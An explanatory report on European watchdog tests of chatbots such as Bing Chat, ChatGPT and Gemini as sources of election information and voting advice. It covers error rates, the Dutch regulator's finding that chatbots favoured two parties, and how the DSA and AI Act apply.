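# European watchdogs' findings on chatbots as election and voting advisers

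## Why do European watchdogs treat chatbot answers as an election matter?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat generate answers to almost anything a user types, sometimes after searching the web. People ask them about elections too, including when the polls open, who is standing and which party suits their opinions. Since 2023, several European watchdogs have tested the answers. Two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, found frequent factual errors in answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot) about the 2023 elections in Switzerland and Germany. In October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) reported that four chatbots matched most of its test voter profiles to one of the same two parties.

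Monique Verdier, vice-chair of the Dutch data protection authority (AP), warned in a press release that chatbots may direct people, without their noticing, to a party that does not fit them best, and that this affects "the integrity of free and fair elections" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). A wrong answer could also be treated as an ordinary product defect, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* (2025), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the AP's report under consumer protection.

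Chatbot errors could plausibly affect the overall vote. Voters often misread party programmes, but when their mistakes are independent, many cancel out. Mistakes that come from one widely used product can all favour the same party, so they add up. The size of the effect depends on how many people ask the chatbot and how many follow its answer.

### The watchdogs and their powers

AlgorithmWatch, with offices in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics both investigate the automated systems of large technology companies. Neither can fine a company or order it to change a product, so they rely mainly on publishing their findings. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also lets vetted researchers request data from the largest services to study risks to society. AlgorithmWatch is using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news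 sites, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

Non-profits can also sue. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' half-yearly review of algorithms in the Netherlands, describes one such case. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta over its Facebook and Instagram feeds, partly because of the platforms' role in informing voters. The judge held that Meta had broken the DSA by making it too hard to find a feed that doesn't use profiling, and gave the company two weeks to fix this or face penalties of up to €5 million. Meta appealed against the deadline and got until the end of 2025.

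The AP is a public regulator with two roles. It supervises the processing of personal data, where it can impose fines, and since January 2023 it has also coordinated Dutch oversight of algorithms and AI (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The chatbot test was part of the coordinating role, in which a directorate for algorithm coordination monitors and reports on how algorithms affect fundamental rights and public values. The AP said the study aimed to spot trends early. In its October 2025 publication, the AP warned voters against using chatbots to choose a party and called on providers to prevent such use, but it imposed no penalty and did not find that any company had broken the law.

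The AP also could not have switched to its DSA powers. In the Netherlands, the consumer and market regulator, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), coordinates the DSA, and the AP supervises a part of it on the transparency of recommendation systems. Neither had jurisdiction in the Meta case, because Meta has its European seat in Ireland and its platforms belong to the DSA's largest class. Enforcement lay with the Irish regulator and the European Commission.

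### How a voting aid differs from a chatbot

Dutch voters have long had voting aids, such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to help them find a party that fits their views. These questionnaires, like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, compare a user's answers with the parties' recorded positions using a published rule. Researchers call them voting advice applications. The simplest rule gives a party one point for each statement on which it agrees with the user.

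Suppose a voter agrees with party A on three of five statements and with party B on the other two, so A leads by 3 points to 2. The voting aid then lets her mark the statements that matter most to her and counts those double. If she marks the two on which she agrees with B, B leads by 4 points to 3, even though her opinions haven't changed.

As the example shows, a voting aid's answer to "Which party fits me best?" depends on which statements its makers chose and how they count the answers. But a user who dislikes the result, a journalist or a rival party can look up the rule, redo the calculation and see which answers decided it. The AP relies heavily on this point when it contrasts voting aids with chatbots. It also maintains that Kieskompas and StemWijzer give no voting advice, only information on where the parties stand and which of them match the user's preferences. That distinction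 seems weak, since putting a party at the top of a ranked list is much like recommending it. The better reason to prefer voting aids is that people can check their results.

A chatbot has no such rule to inspect. It generates its answer word by word from patterns in its training data, and sometimes from web pages it retrieves at the time. The AP objects that outsiders cannot verify the training data and that the web material may be wrong or out of date. If the voter in the example told a chatbot that two of her five opinions mattered most, she could not tell whether it had doubled their weight, tripled it or ignored the remark. If she asked for its reasoning, the chatbot would generate the explanation in the same way, and that explanation might not describe how it produced the first answer.

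Voting advice is harder to give when there are many parties. Where two parties dominate, a rough sense of left and right is enough to match most voters to the nearer one. The AP's press release alone names ten Dutch parties, and those with similar politics agree on a great deal. If two parties take the same position on four statements out of five, only the fifth distinguishes them, and a chatbot with vague or outdated information about that position will mix them up. Parties also merge and rewrite their programmes between elections. GroenLinks and the PvdA, the green and labour parties, ran on a joint list in 2025, while years of web pages about them as separate parties stayed online. The makers of a voting aid deal with this by recording every party's position afresh for each election.

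### How many voters ask

The best Dutch figures come from *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities. Before the election of 29 October 2025, AlgoSoc surveyed 1,220 people through the LISS panel, a standing survey panel run by the research institute Centerdata. It asked how likely they were to use ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Overall, 10% thought it likely, 13% said they might and 77% thought it unlikely, with large differences by age.

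| Age group | Likely | Might | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

These are statements about what people expected to do, so they don't measure actual use. The question was also broad enough to count someone who wants a chatbot to explain a dispute over housing policy alongside someone who wants to know whom to vote for. However, de León, Votta and colleagues, who wrote up the results, suspect that some respondents hid a habit they thought others would disapprove of, which would make the results too low.

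Their extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens seems too high, though, because that is about a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million. That is still a lot of people in a country where around 70,000 votes are enough for a seat in the House of Representatives, but the survey doesn't show how many of them would follow the advice.

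Timing adds to the concern. De León and colleagues note that many people consult StemWijzer or Kieskompas only days before an election, and they expect people to use chatbots in the same way. A voter who gets a wrong answer that late has little time to come across a correction. The age pattern also matches news habits. According to the AP's 2026 review, 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

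### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the strongest legal basis for treating chatbot answers as an election risk. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These companies must assess the systemic risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. The law lists negative effects on electoral processes among these risks, along with illegal content and harm to minors. Because the duty covers the risk from a service as a whole, a regulator does not have to show that a particular false answer changed a vote.

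In March 2024 the Commission issued guidelines on how the largest platforms and search engines should handle elections. They cover generative AI as well as social media, and say that a service that produces election information with AI should, as far as possible, draw on reliable sources such as the electoral authorities. They also recommend a review after each election. The guidelines are advice on how to meet the DSA's duties, and a company may choose other measures that work equally well.

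The DSA already applied to Bing, which the Commission had designated as a very large search engine in April 2023. The law covered Bing Chat's answers about the German state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, but not those about the Swiss federal election of the same month, because Switzerland is not an EU member.

In March 2024, the Commission sent Microsoft and several other large services a request for information about the risks of generative AI, including invented answers that could mislead voters. In May, it sent Microsoft a legally binding request for internal documents and data about Bing's AI features that the company had not supplied, and threatened a fine if Microsoft missed the deadline. Such requests are used to gather evidence and do not establish a breach.

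ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, stayed outside the top tier for much longer, and this shaped what the Dutch authorities could do after their 2025 election. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter the interior minister sent to parliament in March, describes two approaches. On 10 December 2025 the ACM asked the relevant very large platforms and search engines, which did not yet include ChatGPT, to share an internal review of how they had handled the election and to publish a public version, as the Commission's guidelines recommend. All of them replied, some to report that the review was still under way. The ministry relied on talks with chatbot companies. It had spoken to OpenAI and Anthropic about their responsibility for public debate and the election process, and planned to stay in touch about reliable election information. The minister called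 the growing use of chatbots as voting aids worrying, but the letter records no commitment from either company.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include independent audits and access to data for researchers.

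It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The user count for the threshold is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to a figure Vermeulen and Lemoine cite. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and may well do so when someone types in ten opinions and asks for a matching party. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also suggest that the chat function could still be covered, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service and the chat function is arguably one. If that argument fails, the same voting recommendation could fall under the election-risk duties only when ChatGPT has searched the web.

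### Is a chatbot that gives voting advice a high-risk system?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, works more like product-safety law. AI systems with certain high-risk uses must meet strict requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. One of these uses is "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, lawmakers included it to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference, and democracy from harm. A system is covered only if it is intended to have such influence and people are directly exposed to its output, which excludes software that schedules a party's rallies.

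The AP argued in October 2025 that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements, to ensure they are accurate and consistent. One objection is that ChatGPT is not intended as a voting aid. The AP itself noted that chatbot makers did not develop their products for that purpose, though it gave this as a reason to distrust chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) makes the objection in legal terms, arguing that users decide what to do with a general-purpose tool and so define its intended purpose in the regulatory sense. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may then take on the provider's obligations.

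That reasoning makes some sense for a company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool, but it works badly for a voter using one at home. The Act defines a deployer as a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use, so the duties would pass from OpenAI to practically no one. The reasoning also fits poorly with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

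The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are closer to the AP's position. The part on general principles proposes that a provider which presents its system as useful for nearly everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, should count as intending those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if the provider's examples and marketing contradicted it.

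The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classes as high-risk any AI system designed to ask people about their political views and présent the party closest to them. General-purpose chatbots stay outside the category if they have "sufficient safeguards", for example if they clearly reply that they cannot give voting advice, or if they stick to neutral facts such as voting procedures and links to party websites.

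The Commission's draft implies that a chatbot that readily names a party would be covered. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a non-profit that supports democracy, reads the draft this way in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). EPD welcomes the result but complains that the Commission has made the point hard to find in the text, and asks for an explicit rule on what counts as a sufficient safeguard. The complaint is fair, because chatbot providers could use the same paragraph of the draft to argue that they are not covered. The Commission writes there that a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", and on that basis excludes general recommendation algorithms that happen to show political content. A provider could claim that its chatbot should be excluded for the same reason.

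On balance, the AP's view is more convincing than the objection, at least when a provider markets its chatbot as an adviser on anything and lets it answer when someone asks which party to vote for. It is less convincing when a provider makes a serious attempt to block such answers. The dispute would then be about whether the block works, which a regulator can test. In its 2026 review, the AP reported that providers had earlier described measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and that these measures often failed.

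In a footnote to the draft, the Commission explains that a traditional voting aid with a static questionnaire and fixed scoring does not qualify as an AI system. The AI Act would therefore impose no duties on the points calculation described above, but could impose many on a chatbot attempting the same match. This difference seems defensible because anyone can check the points calculation.

The guidelines will not be legally binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In September 2026, EPD expected the Commission to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

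The duties were due to apply to systems on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The AP objected that a pause would make providers feel less urgency to prepare. The EU adopted the delay in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already on the market before that date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. When France elects a president in the spring of 2027, OpenAI will have to account for ChatGPT's election risks under the DSA, but the AI Act will not yet require any chatbot provider to deliver the accuracy that the AP asked for.

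## How often did Bing Chat get the 2023 Swiss and German elections wrong?

About 31% of Bing Chat's answers contained a factual error, 39% avoided the question in some way and 30% were accurate. These figures come from AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), which covered the Swiss federal election and the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of October 2023.

The findings describe Bing Chat as it was in 2023. Microsoft launched it that February as part of its search engine, combining OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with Bing's index of the web. Bing Chat ran a search, extracted passages from the pages it found and generated an answer with links to its sources. The free version of ChatGPT could not yet search the web, so Bing Chat was the natural choice for a test about current events.

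### How the test worked

The two non-profits wanted questions that voters might type. They held a workshop with political scientists, other academics and journalists from Swiss and German broadcasters, drafted a list in English and gave it to native speakers to translate. The questions covered how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and what parties and candidates wanted. The team later added questions about a scandal in the Bavarian campaign, in which the leader of the Freie Wähler, a conservative party in the state government, was accused of having distributed an antisemitic leaflet as a schoolboy.

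From 21 August to 2 October 2023, the team used automated browsers to ask Bing Chat these questions through Swiss and German internet connections, with matching language and region settings. The browsers had no search history and used the chatbot's default "Balanced" setting. Bing's defences against automated access kept interrupting them, so the team could run only 867 of its 3,515 prompts. Because some of these ran every day, the team still collected 5,759 question-and-answer pairs.

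Thirteen people from the two organisations then coded 1,374 of the pairs. They first looked for factual errors, which could be plausible but false statements or complete inventions. A single error put the whole answer in this category. They classed an error-free answer as evasion if the chatbot had refused, answered a different question, disputed the question or added a disclaimer, and counted the rest as accurate. They could also mark an answer in any category for political imbalance.

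The accuracy figure is strict because the coders counted a correct answer as an evasion if it warned that the information might change. They gave 173 answers the disclaimer label. Even if all of these had otherwise been correct, the accurate share would rise only from 30% to 43%.

### Results by language and by election

The report's counts by language and by election both add up to 420 answers with errors, 538 evasions and 416 accurate answers, so about 31% of answers contained errors and 30% were accurate. One passage swaps these two percentages, and the executive summary rounds the error rate up to "one third".

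| | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasion | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Switzerland | 744 | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| Bavaria | 359 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Hesse | 271 | 51% | 16% | 34% |
| All answers | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Bing Chat's low French score may be due to the election it was asked about rather than the language. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that the chatbot mainly worked in English, and they took the French score as a sign that it handled other languages badly. But they asked questions in French only about the Swiss election, and the answers about that election were poor in the other languages too. Only 69 of the 421 Swiss answers in German and English, or 16%, were accurate, which is slightly worse than the French figure. In Bavaria and Hesse, where the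 team used the same two languages, 46% were accurate.

The French score probably reflects the Swiss election more than the French language. Swiss voters choose from separate lists of candidates in 26 cantons, which gives a chatbot many more names to mix up, and the questions about Switzerland may also have been harder. The gap between English and German could still be due to language, but the published totals don't show how many of the English questions concerned Switzerland.

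### What the errors looked like

Some of the errors could have changed how a person voted. On 12 September, Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler at 4% in the Bavarian polls, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*, which presented interim findings shortly before the election. Forecasts that day gave the party between 12% and 17%. Parties need 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so a supporter who believed the chatbot might have thought that voting for the party would be a waste. In another answer, Bing Chat said the party was losing support because of the leaflet affair, when it was gaining support.

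In Hesse, Bing Chat repeatedly named Volker Bouffier as the lead candidate of the conservative CDU, though he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. Its Swiss answers were also out of date. All twelve answers about which parties were standing listed the CVP, and eight listed the BDP, although the two had merged to form Die Mitte in 2021. These counts appear in The Decoder's *Microsoft "unable or unwilling" to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023), a news report on the study.

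Bing Chat often had access to the right information but did not use it consistently. The team asked it thirteen times, in German, who was running in Hesse. On 21 August, the answer included Bouffier and gave 28 January as the election date. Three days later, the chatbot named the correct candidates, and a week after that it again named outdated ones. Overall, it got this question right about a fifth of the time. A language model generates its words partly by chance, so it can answer a question correctly for one person and incorrectly for the next.

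The most damaging answers were about corruption. When asked why a particular politician faced corruption allegations, Bing Chat often invented some. Its false stories included a Swiss member of parliament taking money from a pharmaceutical lobby group and a candidate writing to the judiciary to falsely accuse a colleague over an illegal party donation. When the team repeated such a prompt, the chatbot never generated the same story twice.

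Bing Chat often made errors even when it cited reputable sources. It cited the Swiss public broadcaster SRF 190 times, and 74 of those citations, or 39%, appeared in answers with a factual error, even though SRF had reported the facts correctly. The proportion was the same for ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information site for citizens. (The report's text says that SRF appeared in 39% of the incorrect answers, which would be more than twice as many.) Users therefore had no reason to trust an answer more because it cited SRF, and those who spotted a mistake might have blamed the broadcaster.

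### Why the study says little about bias

The coders marked only 103 answers, about 7%, as politically imbalanced, compared with 420 as containing factual errors. The imbalanced answers were mostly replies to prompts that called for a judgement. For example, when asked which Swiss politicians especially championed freedom, Bing Chat listed four from the right-wing SVP and one from the liberal FDP.

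The imbalance label was loose. One example in *Generative AI and elections* is an answer to someone who had asked how to volunteer for the Social Democrats. The chatbot suggested canvassing, phoning voters and donating, and it could hardly have answered without concentrating on one party. The published figures also don't show which parties gained from the imbalance. A rate of 7% could mean that the chatbot favoured one party throughout or that it favoured different parties at different times, and only the first would accumulate across many users. The Dutch data protection authority tested for that kind of skew two years later.

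### How reliable are the figures?

The 31% error rate applies to this list of questions, and voters may have asked very different ones. The non-profits had no record of real conversations, so they relied on experts' guesses about what people would ask. They also repeated some questions far more than others. The nine most frequent questions produced 372 of the coded answers, more than a quarter, and one question about candidates in Switzerland produced 89 of them. A different mix could have made the overall rate considerably higher or lower.

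Some prompts were leading. A request to explain why a politician faces corruption allegations presupposes that the allegations exist, and few voters would type it unless they had already heard a rumour. Such prompts are useful for testing whether a chatbot will accept a false premise, but they inflate an error rate that people then read as typical. Bing Chat also failed often on plain questions about candidates and polls, so it would have done poorly even without the leading prompts.

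In most cases one person judged each answer and consulted a colleague only when in doubt. The non-profits published no measure of how often two coders would have reached the same verdict. AlgorithmWatch's Swiss office was more careful in a 2026 study of the sources behind AI search summaries. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports that at least two people independently classified 178 web pages. They agreed on the topic of 87% of the pages and, among those, on the exact political position of 83%. In the Bing Chat study, coders would probably have agreed more readily on whether an election date was wrong than on whether an answer was evasive or one-sided, so the count of factual errors is likely the study's most dependable result. The team also released its prompts and labels, so others can check the coding.

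The study's largest gap is that it didn't compare Bing Chat with ordinary search. A voter who clicked through Bing's normal results might also have landed on an old page that named Bouffier as the CDU's leader in Hesse. The study gives good grounds for calling Bing Chat unreliable, but it can't show that voters would have been better informed without it. There is some reason to think they would have been, since a list of links shows several sources and often their dates, whereas Bing Chat merged them into one confident answer.

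### Microsoft's reply and the retest

Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch that it had corrected some of the answers and that Bing Chat now drew on the top search results. It also pointed to a "Precise" mode for more exact answers and, in a press statement, recommended it for sensitive topics.

That objection has some merit. According to The Decoder, Precise mode ran entirely on GPT-4, while the Balanced mode used in the test also relied on Microsoft's own models and reportedly made up more. The study may therefore understate what the best available version could do. But Bing Chat's home page still opened in Balanced mode when the non-profits wrote their final report, and most people don't change default settings. Balanced was the right choice for a study of what voters were likely to see, although a smaller test of Precise would have shown whether Microsoft's advice worked.

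In November 2023, after all three elections, the researchers ran a retest by hand. They repeated six prompts they had shared with Microsoft and added 14 the company had not seen. Bing Chat reported the Bavarian polls correctly in both of its answers and described the leaflet affair accurately. It had previously recommended four Telegram channels for information about the Swiss elections, three of which were extremist or leaned that way. In the retest it declined to recommend any, and it replied in English to a question asked in German.

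The chatbot still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong parties and cantons. In two of three attempts, it again invented a scandal about a politician, and one of those answers cited AlgorithmWatch as a source.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem". The retest was too small to support a conclusion that broad, and it found improvements. It better supports the narrower criticism that Microsoft had fixed particular answers but not the underlying weakness. A company can easily block questions about Telegram, but it can't anticipate every politician someone might ask a leading question about.

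### Three German state elections in 2024

AlgorithmWatch repeated the exercise on a much larger scale before the September 2024 elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. In a first round with the company CASM Technology, it put 512 prompts to Microsoft's Copilot (the renamed Bing Chat), Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and collected 107,021 answers between 29 July and 12 August (Marsh, 2024, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*). The new coding scheme corrected a weakness of the old one by allowing answers with a cautionary note to count as accurate. Marsh found that safeguards had improved since 2023 for every model except GPT-3.5, but still judged the chatbots unsuitable as a source of political information.

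By the end of September the collection had grown to 817 prompts and 598,717 answers, and the final results were more favourable to Microsoft. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that Copilot had blocked about 35% of election questions in August and now blocked about 80%. A manual check found clear factual inaccuracies in only 5–10% of the answers it did give. If both figures apply to the same set of questions, Copilot gave a clearly wrong answer to one or two in every hundred, but left most unanswered.

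Copilot blocked about 80% of questions about election procedures, for which official answers are easy to find. But it sometimes blocked as few as 2% of questions about parties and candidates, the area where the 2023 study had found the invented scandals.

AlgorithmWatch credits its own research with the improvement in Copilot. It had reported its findings on the 1 September elections to all three companies, and when it tested again for the Brandenburg vote three weeks later, only Microsoft's product had changed. The timing makes AlgorithmWatch's account plausible, though Microsoft may have had other reasons to tighten its safeguards.

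The other models did worse when researchers reached them through an API, an interface that lets software send questions directly to a model. Gemini's answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The rate was about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. Google objected that ordinary users would not see these answers, and AlgorithmWatch confirmed that the Gemini chatbot in a web browser blocked election questions very effectively. The API results are better evidence of what the models would have produced without such a block, and of the risk to people who use other products built on them.

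According to usage data supplied by Microsoft, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were likely about the elections in the four days around each vote. Some may have come from people looking for the results. The states had millions of voters between them, so even a high error rate on so few queries could have misled only a small part of the electorate.

### How accurate are chatbots now?

Recent European research doesn't provide an error rate to compare with the one from 2023. AlgorithmWatch studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, before three more German state elections in September 2026. Reuter (2026) reports in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* that AlgorithmWatch sent almost 4,500 queries through a data interface that Google provides for researchers under the Digital Services Act. Google showed summaries much less often for election questions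 than for non-political ones. Questions about polls never produced a summary, while questions about parties and candidates did so 40–50% of the time. Nearly half of the links led to fewer than ten sources, and the summaries often described candidates' positions in flattering terms. These findings don't establish how many summaries were wrong.

The Swiss study that Hertweck describes also examined sources rather than accuracy. It was meant to cover both Bing and Google before a referendum in June 2026, but within days the share of Bing searches that returned an AI summary fell from around 80% to almost nothing. Hertweck suspects that Microsoft had detected the automated queries, which would mean that Bing's defences were still limiting outside research three years after the original test.

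The best current figures come from the United States, where several groups tested chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR article, covered one study in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products on behalf of a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

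According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, about a third of the answers on voting from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Copilot's rate is close to the 20% that the European coders found for Bing Chat in English, but the questions, elections and standards differed too much to tell whether the chatbot has got better or worse.

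Such results depend heavily on how an error is defined. In September, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on an American study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. Incomplete answers may still be accurate, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the 13.9%. Nix also noted that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had become more willing to answer questions about the midterms. Accuracy matters more where companies relax the blocks that kept voters from seeing bad answers in 2024.

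Chatbots still make basic mistakes on longer tasks. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots prepare guides for addresses in every US county. Among more than 3,000 guides, one from ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and one from Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district in 48% of cases. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. Bing Chat, by contrast, had often misreported accurate pages. A better model can avoid that mistake, but a chatbot that faithfully summarises an inaccurate page needs a way to identify reliable sources.

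## Why did chatbots send so many Dutch voter profiles to the same two parties?

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) reported that in more than 56% of cases, the first choice of four chatbots was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the greens and the labour party. The AP thinks the chatbots could distinguish left-wing voters from right-wing ones but had trouble separating similar parties, so they named the obvious party on each side. That explanation is plausible, but the test did not isolate the cause.

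### How the test worked

The AP had seen media reports of people asking chatbots for voting advice and getting slanted, random or incorrect answers. To check this, it needed test voters whose best match it already knew. According to the AP's 2026 review, staff used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build voter profiles that fit the positions of different parties. They gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which the French company Mistral makes. They then asked for a top three and checked whether the advice agreed with the party behind each profile.

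Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, gives 200 for each party then in parliament. Fifteen parties had won seats in the 2023 election, which would make 3,000 profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in all. Both could be right if the AP built 100 profiles per party from each voting aid and Al Jazeera counted only one set, but that is a guess. Either number is too large for chance to explain a result of 56%.

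### Which parties came first

The AP's press release gives exact figures only for the two leading parties combined. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%. These add up to slightly less than the AP's total, presumably because of rounding.

| Party | What it is | How often it came first |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | Hard right, anti-immigration | About 30% |
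| GroenLinks-PvdA | Greens and labour | About 25% |
| D66 | Progressive liberals | Much less often |
| VVD | Centre-right liberals | Much less often |
| SP | Socialists | Much less often |
| PvdD | Party for the Animals | Much less often |
| CDA | Christian Democrats | Almost never |
| BBB | Farmers' party | Almost never |
| SGP | Orthodox Protestants | Almost never |
| DENK | Left-leaning, with many supporters from migrant families | Almost never |

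The chatbots almost never put the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that the chatbots recommended JA21, a right-wing party founded in 2020, surprisingly often for a young party with relatively little media coverage.

### How far the advice was off

If the AP used equal numbers of profiles for fifteen parties, a chatbot that matched them all correctly would put each party first in one of every fifteen cases. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together would come first in about 13% of cases, less than a quarter of the share the AP found. With more parties in the test, the correct share would be lower.

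The same assumption gives a minimum for the number of wrong answers. Out of every 100 profiles, about 13 were built for the two leading parties, but the chatbots put one of those parties first for 56. Even if they matched all 13 correctly, the other 43 were wrong, which is about half of the 87 profiles built for other parties. One chatbot, which the press release does not name, put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80% of cases, so it must have misdirected over three quarters of the other parties' profiles.

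These figures cover only first choices. A chatbot that matched a CDA profile with the PVV first might still have listed the CDA second or third. A careful user could then have compared the three parties, but many people would probably look only at the first.

### Why the polls are the wrong yardstick

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien point out that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were also the two parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats. But the AP asked the chatbots which party suited a particular person. Polls only show how many people support a party, so the two parties' popularity doesn't justify recommending them to voters whose views fit another party better.

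The AP gave the chatbots a set of political opinions and asked for advice, so a party's popularity was not a sensible guide, as it would be for predicting a stranger's vote from very little information. The AP also did not sample its profiles from the electorate, so the small SGP counted for as much as the PVV.

The chatbots didn't follow the polls closely either. The CDA was polling close behind the leaders, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), yet it almost never came first in the test. On election day, D66 finished narrowly ahead of the PVV. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won 46 of the 150 seats, or 31%, compared with 56% of the chatbots' first choices.

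### A pull towards two poles

The chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV, a pattern the AP calls a "vacuum cleaner effect". This produced a simpler and more polarised picture of Dutch politics than the voting aids give.

Favouring the same two parties differs from a general lean to the left or right. The PVV came first only about five percentage points more often than GroenLinks-PvdA, and more of the fifteen parties may have been right-wing. In that case, a chatbot that matched every profile to the correct side would still have put the PVV first more often. Testing for a lean would require counting how many left-wing profiles were matched to right-wing parties, and vice versa.

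A chatbot that recommends the wrong party on a voter's own side of the political spectrum can still affect who governs. All the other major parties had ruled out supporting the PVV in power, so a VVD supporter who followed a chatbot's advice to vote for the PVV would have moved a vote from a possible governing party to one with almost no chance of governing. Because both parties are on the right, a study that measured only left-right bias would have missed this error.

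The AP's 2026 review stresses that the chatbots almost never recommended centrist parties. The October results suggest a broader problem, because the chatbots seem to have overlooked the SGP, BBB and DENK as well as large parties in the centre. These three small parties have distinctive programmes, on religion, farming and discrimination respectively, which should have made them fairly easy to recognise.

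### The AP's explanation

The AP attributed the results to the way chatbots work, not to deliberate bias. Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Euronews that language models are "basically statistical machines" that predict missing words. He said it is not surprising that when someone's views are towards one end of the political spectrum, a model produces a party that fits that side and "seems like a safe choice". He added that AI can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues but not all.

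Suppose a profile agrees with the SGP on everything, and the PVV shares many of those positions on immigration and crime. Far more has been written about the PVV, so its name appears with those positions much more often in a model's training data. The model would name the SGP only if it gave enough weight to the few answers on which the two parties differ, such as those about Sunday rest or abortion.

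Some results are hard to explain if prominence was the main cause. The VVD led every Dutch government from 2010 to 2024 and must be among the country's most written-about parties, yet it came first much less often than the PVV. JA21, which won one seat in 2023, came up more often than its prominence would suggest.

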